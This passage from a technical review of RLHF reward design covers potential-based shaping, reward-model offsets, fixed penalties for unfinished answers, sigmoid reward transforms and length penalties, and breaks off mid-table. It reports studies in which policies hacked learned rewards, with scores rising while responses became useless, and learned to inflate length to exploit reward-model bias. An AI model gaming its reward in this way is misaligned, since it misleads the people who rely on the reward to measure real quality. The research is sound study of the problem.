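In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They split the response into tokens, phrases or sentences, blank out different combinations and rescore what remains. Each piece's reward is its average effect on the score. These rewards add up to the original score, so this method also preserves both optima. They report faster learning and higher final rewards than with attention-based credit.

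Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO in later comparisons by Li and colleagues. On a question-answering task with LLaMA-7B, the mean reward was 1.46 for ordinary PPO, 3.48 for RED and −0.43 for attention-based credit. With Llama 3 8B, the figures were 3.97, 5.63 and 2.48. Attention-based credit also fell below ordinary PPO on Reddit summaries, where Chan and colleagues had found a small gain. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture what determines the reward model's score.

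*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared RED with GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RED did worse on all four measures. Its mean reward was 6.14 against GRPO's 10.87, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, was 13% against 37%.

### When a potential has no effect

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO from the assumption that the reward arrives only at the end, so that a crucial reasoning step and a filler word get identical credit. Only the total R_i of each response enters the formula, so the shift of −Φ(x) drops out of the advantage:

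$$A_i' = \frac{(R_i-\Phi(x)) - (\text{mean}(R)-\Phi(x))}{\text{std}(R-\Phi(x))} = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} = A_i$$

The result is the same without the division. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also finds that any reward shared by a whole group has no effect. The term cancels in the advantages, so clipping the updates or making several passes over the batch can't restore it.

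The potential can matter only if the algorithm credits tokens separately. Suppose it credits each token with all the reward that arrives from that token onwards. Without shaping, every token gets r. With shaping, the later potentials cancel and the token chosen in state s_t gets

$$r - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential acts as a baseline for that position in the text. Φ(s_t) is the same whichever token the model picks next, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update, only its noise. A potential that predicts the final score well reduces the noise, and a poor one can increase it.

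*OPPO* (2026) describes a token's ideal advantage as the change it causes in V(s), the expected final reward from a partly written response. With Φ = V, each token's shaped reward already equals this advantage. RED's potential is a rougher estimate of V because it comes from scoring unfinished text with a reward model, and reward models normally learn from finished responses. This mismatch may be one reason for RED's uneven results.

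PPO already uses a value function as its baseline. In an appendix, Li and colleagues prove that if this value function is exact, shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged. They also claim that shaping speeds up convergence, but this can't follow from a proof that the updates are identical. Any gain has to come from errors in the learned value function, which are largest early in training and on long responses. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that spreading the reward helped most when the texts were long.

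The cancellation also gives a way to check published results. Li and colleagues tested RED with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which normally compares each response's total reward with the mean of the others in its group. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, the mean reward was −0.08 for ordinary RLOO, 0.25 with RED and −0.72 with attention-based credit. If the implementation used only totals, all three runs had the same training signal and the differences are random variation. Real differences would mean that it used the token rewards separately. The tables have no error bars to help decide between these explanations. The same reasoning applies to Hu and colleagues' comparison, because RED on totals alone would have been identical to GRPO.

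### The Length Value Model

Reward models are one source of potentials. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose another, a network that forecasts how much of a response is still to come. They assign a cost of 1 − γ to each token and discount later costs by γ, so with n tokens left the target is

$$-(1-\gamma^n)$$

The target is 0 when the response is finished and approaches −1 as the remaining length grows. With γ = 0.999, it is −0.095 for 100 remaining tokens and −0.632 for 1,000. Training needs no human labels because every position in a sampled response provides an exact target. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, predicted response lengths from the prompt alone with an average relative error of 9.8% in mathematics and 17.1% in instruction following.

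Zhang and colleagues would turn the forecast into a potential by freezing the network, using its output as Φ and setting Φ to zero at the end-of-text token. Suppose a model that is about 100 tokens from finishing writes a word that opens a new line of reasoning, and the forecast rises to 1,000 tokens. The potential falls from −0.095 to −0.632, so in undiscounted training the shaping reward for that word is −0.537. This penalty immediately signals that the model has taken a longer route, but later shaping rewards cancel it as the model works through the extra reasoning and the potential climbs back to zero.

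Zhang and colleagues contrast this with subtracting a multiple of the length from the final reward, which changes the policy's objective. They also describe making the per-token penalty part of the objective, which they say would favour shorter responses. The same network could therefore be used in a method that preserves the optimal policy or in one that deliberately changes it.

They tested neither in reinforcement learning. Their experiments use the forecasts during generation to raise the probability of tokens that lead to shorter continuations. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.0% with an average of 6,595 tokens. Steering cut the average to 5,611 tokens and the score to 54.2%. A version of the model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty scored 51.3% with 5,599 tokens. The forecasts are therefore good enough to control length with some loss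 of accuracy, but these results don't show that the potential would speed up training. As a baseline, a length forecast can reduce noise only to the extent that the remaining length predicts the final score, and on many prompts it may predict little.

### Do the methods meet the theorem's conditions?

Zhang and colleagues state the conditions most fully: a fixed potential, a value of zero at the end and the same discount in the shaping term as in the task reward. The discount is easy to get wrong here. The network needs γ below 1, because at γ = 1 the cost per token is zero and there is nothing to forecast. Language-model training usually has no discount. A developer can safely combine the two by keeping the forecasts as they are and adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the developer instead copies the network's γ into the shaping term while summing rewards without a discount, the terms for a response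 of L tokens add up to

$$-\Phi(x) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

Every Φ in the sum is negative, so the second part is a bonus that grows with length. With γ = 0.999 and accurate forecasts after the first token, the bonus is about 0.37 for a 1,000-token response and 0.005 for a 100-token one. A term meant to encourage progress towards the end would therefore reward long answers.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend freezing the potential, because the guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes along with the policy. This is more cautious than necessary. Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials suggests that a developer can update the network between batches, as long as the same version computes all the potentials for the responses to a given prompt.

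*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* fails on the terminal condition. Chu (2026) adds a learned score Φ(x,y) for the whole response to the reward model's score. A small network learns Φ from pairs of responses, so that the combined reward separates the preferred response from the rejected one. Chu writes Φ as a sum of potential differences and argues that the sum depends only on the first and last states, and therefore not on the policy. But the last state is the complete response, which the policy wrote. Without a discount, the sum is φ(x,y) − φ(x), where φ is the underlying potential. Unless φ(x,y) is required to be zero, this sum can be any score.

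Chu includes a training loss that pulls the learned score towards the potential-based form and reports a final value of 0.0034. Because that form has no terminal condition, the low loss is not evidence that the optimum stayed the same. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when this loss is zero.

In the paper's own experiments, however, adding the learned score to GRPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 44.5% to 53.4%. A term that met the terminal condition would have cancelled in GRPO's advantages and had no effect, so if the learned score caused these gains, it did so by changing the objective. The new objective may be better, but then the theorem doesn't protect against a learned score that favours the wrong responses. Chu also claims that shaping can't reduce performance because it preserves the optimum.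 This doesn't follow even for exact shaping, since a poor potential can slow learning.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where they state that their extra rewards are not potential-based and carry no guarantee. A language model writes these rewards for agents in simulated environments. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without the extra rewards to 97.6% with rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs. Shaping without a guarantee can be very useful, but the developer has to check that the agent still does the intended task.

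### Why these methods can't shorten the best answers

The guarantee covers the optimal policy, but real training stops before reaching it. Two runs with the same optimum can therefore end with different policies, as in Chan and colleagues' film reviews, and their responses may differ in length. Hu and colleagues' own method, which isn't potential-based, keeps GRPO's rewards and changes only how the advantage is divided among tokens. Near the end of training, a Llama model trained with this method averaged 498 tokens per response, compared with 605 under GRPO, and earned a higher reward. Response length can change even when the reward function doesn't, but a developer can't count on the change going in a particular direction or lasting through longer training.

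Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, so it does not change the length of that policy's responses, however strongly the potential favours finishing early. Developers who want the best answers to be shorter therefore use other reward terms, which raise the total reward of short responses relative to long ones.

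## Reward-model offsets and fixed scores for unfinished answers

Every RLHF recipe must set the zero point of the reward model's scale and the reward for a response that reaches the length limit without ending. Moving the zero point is harmless by itself, but when unfinished responses get a fixed score, it changes how strongly the objective favours ending within the limit.

### Centring the scores

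Preference data don't determine a reward model's zero point, so it can be almost anywhere. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and trained each reward model with four different random seeds. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had a mean score of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between runs. Its accuracy at predicting the labelers' choices was 66.9% and varied by only 0.3 points.

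Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scores on text from the original model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged 0. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced that project, did the same by scoring all those summaries and building the correction into the reward model's last layer.

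This kind of centring shifts the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither optimum. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that subtracts a different reference value for each prompt. When this was the only change to the reward, RLHF worked no better or worse than before.

### How a fixed score makes the offset matter

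Ziegler and colleagues wanted labelers to judge text that ended at a natural break, so they showed labelers only samples with a break near the end. They enforced the same rule in training by giving a fixed score of −1 to stories without a full stop near the end. They also gave −1 to summaries without a new line between tokens 55 and 75.

Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues noticed that the released model always finished within that limit, and inferred that OpenAI had again used a score of −1, this time for summaries without an end-of-text token. The reason for such a rule is that an unfinished summary has no valid score. The reward model's score is its output at the end-of-text token, the only position where training corrects the output. At other positions the output is almost always negative and has no defined meaning.

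Suppose a developer adds an offset b to the reward model's scores but leaves the −1 alone. Finished responses now earn r + b and unfinished ones −1. Subtracting b from both is a prompt-only shift and changes no optimum, so this is equivalent to rewards of

$$r \ \text{ for finished responses}, \qquad -1-b \ \text{ for unfinished ones}$$

The offset therefore sets the penalty for not finishing. At the KL-regularised optimum, an offset of b multiplies the odds of any finished response over any unfinished one by exp(b/β). With β at 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, raising the scores of finished responses by 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 22,000. The odds between two finished responses stay the same.

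The same −1 thus means different things in different projects. In Ziegler and colleagues' convention, it is one standard deviation below the original model's average, so about 16% of that model's outputs would score lower if the scores are normally distributed. In Stiennon and colleagues' convention, it is one point below the average human summary. Under the preference formula, a one-point gap on the same prompt means labelers would choose the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time.

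Both conventions fix only the average score across prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can be far from that average. Huang and colleagues list the scores of several summaries of one Reddit post. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the −1 rule to those scores, first unchanged and then with 3 added to each.

| Summary | Score | Reward with the −1 rule | Reward if 3 is added to the scores first |
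|---|---|---|---|
| From the PPO-trained model | 2.87 | 2.87 | 5.87 |
| Written by a person | −1.66 | −1.66 | 1.34 |
| From a model trained to imitate human summaries | −3.42 | −3.42 | −0.42 |
| From the original pretrained model, unfinished | −6.72 | −1 | −1 |

The unfinished text is a repetitive ramble and has by far the lowest score. The −1 rule raises its score above those of the human summary and the finished summary from the imitation-trained model. Adding 3 to the scores makes its score the lowest again.

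This example only illustrates the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues report no such failure, and their trained models learned to end their summaries. The optimal policy for this post would still finish, because the best finished summary scores 2.87. The danger is greater early in training. If most finished summaries score around −3, a summary that runs out of tokens gets an above-average reward, and the update makes running out more likely.

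Subtracting a fixed amount from the unfinished response's own score would remove the dependence on the offset, because the offset would then shift every response equally. But that score is undefined, and the −1 rule is meant to replace it.

### Rescaling and whitening

Preference data determine the scale of the scores, because the preference formula turns a score gap into a probability. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, as Ziegler and colleagues did, discards that scale.

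Dividing the scores by 2 acts like doubling β, so β is hard to compare between projects. Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for all model sizes, but the standard deviation of their scores was 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Relative to the spread of the scores, the KL penalty was about 30% weaker for the larger model.

The equivalence holds only if the developer rescales the score alone. Reward whitening, an option in the code of Ziegler and colleagues that Huang and colleagues tested, works differently. It acts on the reward of each token, which already includes that token's share of the KL penalty. In each batch, the code subtracts the mean m, divides by the standard deviation s and adds the mean back, so a token's reward v becomes

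$$\frac{v-m}{s}+m \;=\; \frac{v}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The division scales the score and the KL penalty equally, so their ratio doesn't change. The second part is a constant added to every token's reward, so its total effect grows with the length of the response. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.8, for example, it subtracts 0.025 from each token's reward, or 1 point from a 40-token summary. Whitening can therefore act as a length penalty, provided that the empty positions after a short response don't also receive the constant. With other values of m and s, it would act as a length bonus.

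In the experiment, whitening led to shorter summaries, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them to human-written ones less often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. The lower preference rate therefore seems to come mainly from length, since the judge tended to prefer longer summaries. The per-token constant would explain the shortening, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from whitening's other effects.

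### Passing the score through a curve

Shifting and rescaling keep the reward a straight-line function of the score. Some developers instead use a curve that flattens at the top, so that raising an already high score adds little reward. They hope this limits reward hacking, because reward models are least reliable at extreme scores.

With a curve, the zero point matters even if no response gets a fixed score, because it determines which part of the curve the scores fall on. Wang and colleagues point out that every non-linear transformation is sensitive to the prompt-only shift that preference data leave undetermined. They remove the ambiguity by measuring each score from a reference score for the same prompt:

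$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

They derive this formula from a definition of the goal. A response is good if a labeler would prefer it to the reference response, which has probability σ(r − r_ref) under the preference formula. The goal is for the trained model to sample from the reference policy's responses, with each reweighted by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The KL-regularised optimum reweights by exp(u/β), so u has to be log σ(r − r_ref).

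When r is well below the reference score, u rises one for one with it, but u levels off towards zero once r is above the reference. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference a person would barely notice. With β at 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by 1.01.

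In the earlier example, response A scores 1.0 and response B scores 0.8. With the raw scores, A has a probability of 88% at the KL-regularised optimum. With the transformed scores, A's probability depends on the reference score. It is still 88% if the reference score is 5, but falls to 74% if it is 1 and 50% if it is −4. The unregularised optimum is A in all these cases, because a higher raw score always gives a higher transformed score.

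Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO to be helpful or harmless. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores of the model's own responses to the prompt before RLHF. They repeated the training with many values of β and compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. At every distance, the models trained on transformed scores won more often, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. Because the transformation also changes the effective β, matching the models this way rules out a stronger or weaker KL penalty as the only source of the gain.

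The transformed scores also reduced two habits that the reward models scored too highly, writing answers as lists and advising people to see a professional. The log-sigmoid without centring, which is equivalent to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw score. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, so the gain required both.

With two reward models, the reference scores also serve as weights. Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two judgements are independent, the sum is the log-probability that a response is good in both respects. Lowering the reference score for one property makes its transformed score level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

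Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself as the reward:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\left(r-r_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The sigmoid reward is averaged over ten reference responses by default, though one works well. It lies between 0 and 1 and is steepest where a response ties with the reference. Because no finished response can score below 0, unfinished answers can safely be given a fixed score of −1. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so an unfinished answer scored at −1 would outscore any finished response with less than a 37% chance of beating the reference.

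The experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and compared several reward transformations after one pass through the data. The table's win rates are measured on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the model before PPO and adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score r | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| (r − running mean) / running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
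| (r − running minimum) / (running maximum − minimum) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| log σ(r − r_ref), 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score led to severe reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the responses became useless. But the result for the minimum–maximum method shows that preventing this doesn't require a curve. At any moment, that method only shifts and rescales the score, as dividing by the standard deviation does. It shrinks the reward more because it divides by the whole range, which is larger. Fu and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at 0.005, so the KL penalty was also stronger relative to the smaller reward. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

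The sigmoid also effectively strengthens the KL penalty. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so even near the reference score, using it is like multiplying β by at least 4. The table doesn't compare models at equal KL divergence, so it's unclear how much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from its curve and how much from the stronger penalty.

Other runs show more directly that the position of the curve matters. Centred curves gave higher win rates than the same curves applied to raw scores. When Fu and colleagues moved a steep sigmoid three points to the right, so that it was almost flat at the scores where training began, the policy improved slowly at first and ended up hacking the reward.

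Much of the benefit seems to come from more stable training. The sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, but the policy stayed good for longer, so when to stop mattered less. Gains were smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues see this as evidence that the sigmoid mainly helps PPO's value function, which very large rewards can disrupt and which GRPO doesn't have. The gains may also be smaller because GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any simple rescaling of the reward.

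### A graded penalty near the length limit

When a program checks the answers, the reward has no arbitrary zero. The developer chooses the rewards for right, wrong and unfinished answers and can see the gaps between them. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes how a fixed score for unfinished answers still adds noise to training, because sound reasoning that runs slightly too long gets the same punishment as bad reasoning.

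The recipe's first remedy was to leave responses that hit the limit out of the update altogether. Its second was a penalty that grows as the response approaches the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[8pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

L_max is 20,480 tokens and L_cache is 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at the limit. The penalty is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval, earns 0.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit earns 0, which is more than any wrong answer earns.

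This recipe has no KL penalty, so only the unregularised optimum is relevant. If a problem has correct solutions both below and above 16,384 tokens, those above are no longer optimal. If all its correct solutions are above 16,384 tokens, the shortest is now the best response.

Further reasoning may not lead to the right answer, so the penalty also affects whether it is worth continuing. A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, and using the whole interval from 16,384 tokens to the limit loses 1 point. Continuing to the limit therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Running out of tokens scores −2, compared with −1 for a short wrong answer, so a quick guess is the best response to a problem the model has almost no chance of solving.

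*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, uses the same formula with a maximum penalty of 0.1. A correct answer earns 0.9 more than a wrong one in the right format, so continuing to the length limit raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than about 11 percentage points. The same formula can therefore discourage long reasoning to very different degrees, depending on how much a correct answer adds to the reward.

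Mistral used the penalty to signal that the limit was near, not to shorten the reasoning. Whenever responses stopped getting longer, Mistral raised the threshold where the penalty starts, from 16,000 to 24,000 and then to 32,000 tokens. In an analysis of one run, average reward and response length grew together until responses began to reach the penalty threshold and the limit.

The evidence that the graded penalty improves accuracy is thin. *DAPO* reports the score on the 2024 AIME as its developers added one technique after another to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

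| Technique added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leaving out responses that hit the limit | 36 |
| A higher upper clipping threshold | 38 |
| The graded penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in the update | 42 |
| Discarding prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The graded penalty accounts for 3 points, or about one of the test's 30 problems. Adding the changes in a different order might have given a different figure. Each score is an average over repeated tests of the same trained model, so the scores don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

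*VL Norm* (2025) tested both remedies with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and neither was effective. The graded penalty produced the shortest responses, which limited exploration and performance. Leaving out responses that hit the length limit produced the longest ones, probably because exceeding the limit no longer carried a penalty.

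The objective stated in *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has the same loophole, but the reward used in training does not. The objective maximises the average reward among responses of at most L tokens, so a policy that finishes only 10% of the time but is always right when it does gets a perfect score. The training reward is 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens and 0 otherwise, so the same policy averages 0.1.

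### Truncation as the only length control

Some developers use the token limit itself to shorten responses. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) stops generation at 4,000 tokens during training and gives any unfinished response a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. It used this limit for two models that wrote far longer responses, and a limit of 6,000 for a third. The test allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

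| Model | Training limit | AIME 2024 accuracy, before and after | Average tokens on AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4,000 | 29.8%, 34.4% | 16,916, 3,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 4,000 | 55.4%, 55.6% | 13,241, 3,230 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 6,000 | 66.4%, 63.5% | 9,899, 3,867 |

Earlier attempts at truncation had usually reduced accuracy, and so did this one with ordinary GRPO. At the start of training, nearly half of the prompts had a reward of 0 for all 16 responses, mostly because the responses ran out of tokens. When every response in a group gets the same reward, that reward has no effect under GRPO, so the policy learned mainly from the easy prompts.

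Liu and colleagues kept the same reward but changed the training in three ways. They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, raised the upper clipping threshold, and replaced prompts on which all responses earned the same reward. The first change alone raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points at a similar response length, and with all three the 7-billion-parameter model recovered its original accuracy. Because the objective was unchanged, the accuracy lost under GRPO came from the way it was optimized.

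Response lengths support the same conclusion. The reward is equal for all correct answers under 4,000 tokens, so it does not favour 2,000 tokens over 3,500. Yet responses settled at about 2,000 tokens when uninformative prompts were not replaced. With replacement, they first became much shorter and then grew again to use more of the allowance.

With the improved training, Liu and colleagues also tried three more elaborate length penalties from earlier work. These balanced accuracy and length differently, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. Truncation also used less compute, because generation stops at the limit, while two of the other penalties need the full response.

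The Nemotron model lost 2.9 points on AIME, though its scores on three of the other four tests rose slightly. This loss is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues blame the public training data, which they consider too easy for such a strong model. But the model had averaged 9,899 tokens on AIME before training, so the limit may also have penalised reasoning that it needed. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only part of the weight changes from training to the original model, but its responses were then longer than the fully trained model's, averaging 5,013 tokens on AIME.

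### The limit is already part of the objective

A length limit changes which policy is best, even without an explicit penalty. If a problem's shortest correct solution takes 5,000 tokens, a limit of 4,000 makes every correct solution impossible. The policy can still write the first 4,000 tokens, but it gets no credit for them. The fixed score for unfinished answers then determines only how running out of tokens compares with giving a wrong answer.

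Whether this is a distortion depends on what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, so a penalty for exceeding the limit enforces the task. In reasoning training, developers often set the limit because long responses take compute to generate and memory to store. If users can later set a higher limit, the model has learned a different task from the one they give it.

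Wen and colleagues deliberately varied the limit over three cycles of 640 steps, lowering it from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and raising it again, without changing the reward rule. At the last low point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40.4% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 7,093 tokens. After the limit rose again, the model scored 43.6% with an average of 10,049 tokens. It had also trained for another half cycle by then, but the increase in length is consistent with the higher limit.

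The cycles may add little accuracy. A model trained with a single switch from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens scored 42.8% with 10,453 tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the single-switch model scored 57.6% on the 2024 AIME and the cycled model scored 57.1%, but the cycled model used about 1,400 fewer tokens and scored higher on the three other tests.

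## Subtracting a length penalty from a learned reward model

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount α from the reward model's score for every token. Unlike a token limit, it favours a shorter response over a longer one even when both fit within the limit. The total subtracted depends on the response's length, not only on the prompt, so the penalty changes the KL-regularised optimum. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the reward model overvalues length.

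### The penalty's effect on the optimum

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalised reward r − α|y| into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum:

$$\pi^*_\alpha(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\cdot\;e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$$

The expression before the dot is the unnormalised optimal policy without the length penalty. The penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(−α|y|/β), and renormalising makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

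Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. The short one has 100 tokens and scores 1.0, and the long one has 200 tokens and scores 1.2. With β at 0.1, the optimum changes as follows.

| Penalty per token, α | Reward of the short response | Reward of the long response | Probability of the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 73% |
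| 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.003 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 27% |

The KL penalty makes probability shift smoothly from the long response to the short one as α increases, whereas without it the best response would switch from long to short as soon as α passed 0.002.

The effect grows exponentially with the difference in length. With α at 0.002 and β at 0.1, an extra 100 tokens divides a response's odds by 7.4, and an extra 500 divides them by about 22,000. A penalty that gently shortens one-paragraph summaries can therefore rule out long essays. The factor depends on α/β, so a value of α means little without β.

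### When a penalty corrects an error

The case for a penalty is that the learned score may already be wrong about length. Suppose the score is the response's true quality q plus a bonus of δ for every token:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\delta|y|$$

Without a penalty, training favours long responses by an unintended factor of exp(δ|y|/β). Setting α equal to δ removes this factor exactly and restores the intended optimum. Potential-based shaping would leave the factor in place, because it doesn't change the optimal policy.

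In the example, if δ is 0.002, both responses have a true quality of 0.8, so the right probability for the long one is 50% and the unpenalised 88% is too high. If δ is only 0.001, the true quality is 0.9 for the short response and 1.0 for the long one. The right probability for the long one is then 73%, and a penalty of 0.002 overcorrects.

There is good evidence that training can exploit a preference for length. Park and colleagues studied two sets of human comparisons in which the preferred response was only slightly longer on average (79.6 tokens against 75.7, and 37.9 against 35.2). Models trained on these comparisons with DPO still wrote answers about twice as long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO on a learned reward doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Another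 run, with a reward rule designed to control length, raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the model did not need the extra length to improve.

### Why nobody knows the right strength

A reward model outputs only the total r. Scores and lengths alone can't show how much of a long response's higher score is bias and how much is quality, so any estimate of δ needs a further assumption.

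Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) make this assumption explicit in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They suppose that, over a large set of response pairs, the true difference in quality averages zero for every combination of two lengths. Under this assumption, any trend in score with length is bias. They estimate the trend by local regression, which fits a line around each length and gives more weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract the fitted value from the score. This raised the average score of 33 reward models by about 3 points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response.

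If longer answers really are better, by an average of η per token, the same method estimates a bias of δ + η and also removes the η per token that reflects real quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that part of the correlation between score and length reflects useful information.

Small errors in α also matter, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. An error of 0.001 per token changes the odds between two responses 100 tokens apart by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by a factor of 148 when β is 0.02.

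Even if the average bias is measured perfectly, it may not grow linearly with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. A linear penalty fitted to short responses keeps growing past that point, so it overcorrects long ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, which lets the estimated bias follow a curve.

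The bias also varies across prompts and reward models, and can change sign. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question, it compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and with a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often, so they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer responses in mathematics.

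The correlation between score and length can also change sign across types of prompt for a single reward model. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and measured the correlation within each set. For a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average was −0.06 on general instructions and +0.03 on mathematics. For one of Skywork's models, it was +0.07 on general instructions and about −0.01 on mathematics.

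If the bias on prompt x is δ(x), a single α leaves an error factor of

$$e^{(\delta(x)-\alpha)|y|/\beta}$$

A single α cancels the length bias only on prompts where δ(x) = α. Where δ(x) is negative, the reward model scores long responses too low, and the penalty lowers their scores further.

The right correction can also change during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learned a reward by training a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the policy's own responses, using eight features that included length. At first, the classifier gave length a positive weight. When it was frozen and the policy was trained on its score, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. When the classifier was repeatedly refitted to the policy's latest responses, the average stayed near 648. A judge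 model preferred the policy trained with refitting to the original model 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen classifier. A frozen classifier without the length feature worked almost as well as refitting, at 83.7%.

### Early evidence from PPO

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made length bias a central topic in RLHF research. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings: WebGPT, which has long-form questions with human preferences; Stack, which has technical questions with preferences taken from upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

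They sorted the responses into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the score rose within each band. The rest of the improvement came from moving to longer bands. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all, using a reward that depended only on how close the response came to a target length L:

$$1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

The win rates in the table are against the model before PPO, according to a panel of simulated annotators.

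| Setting | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
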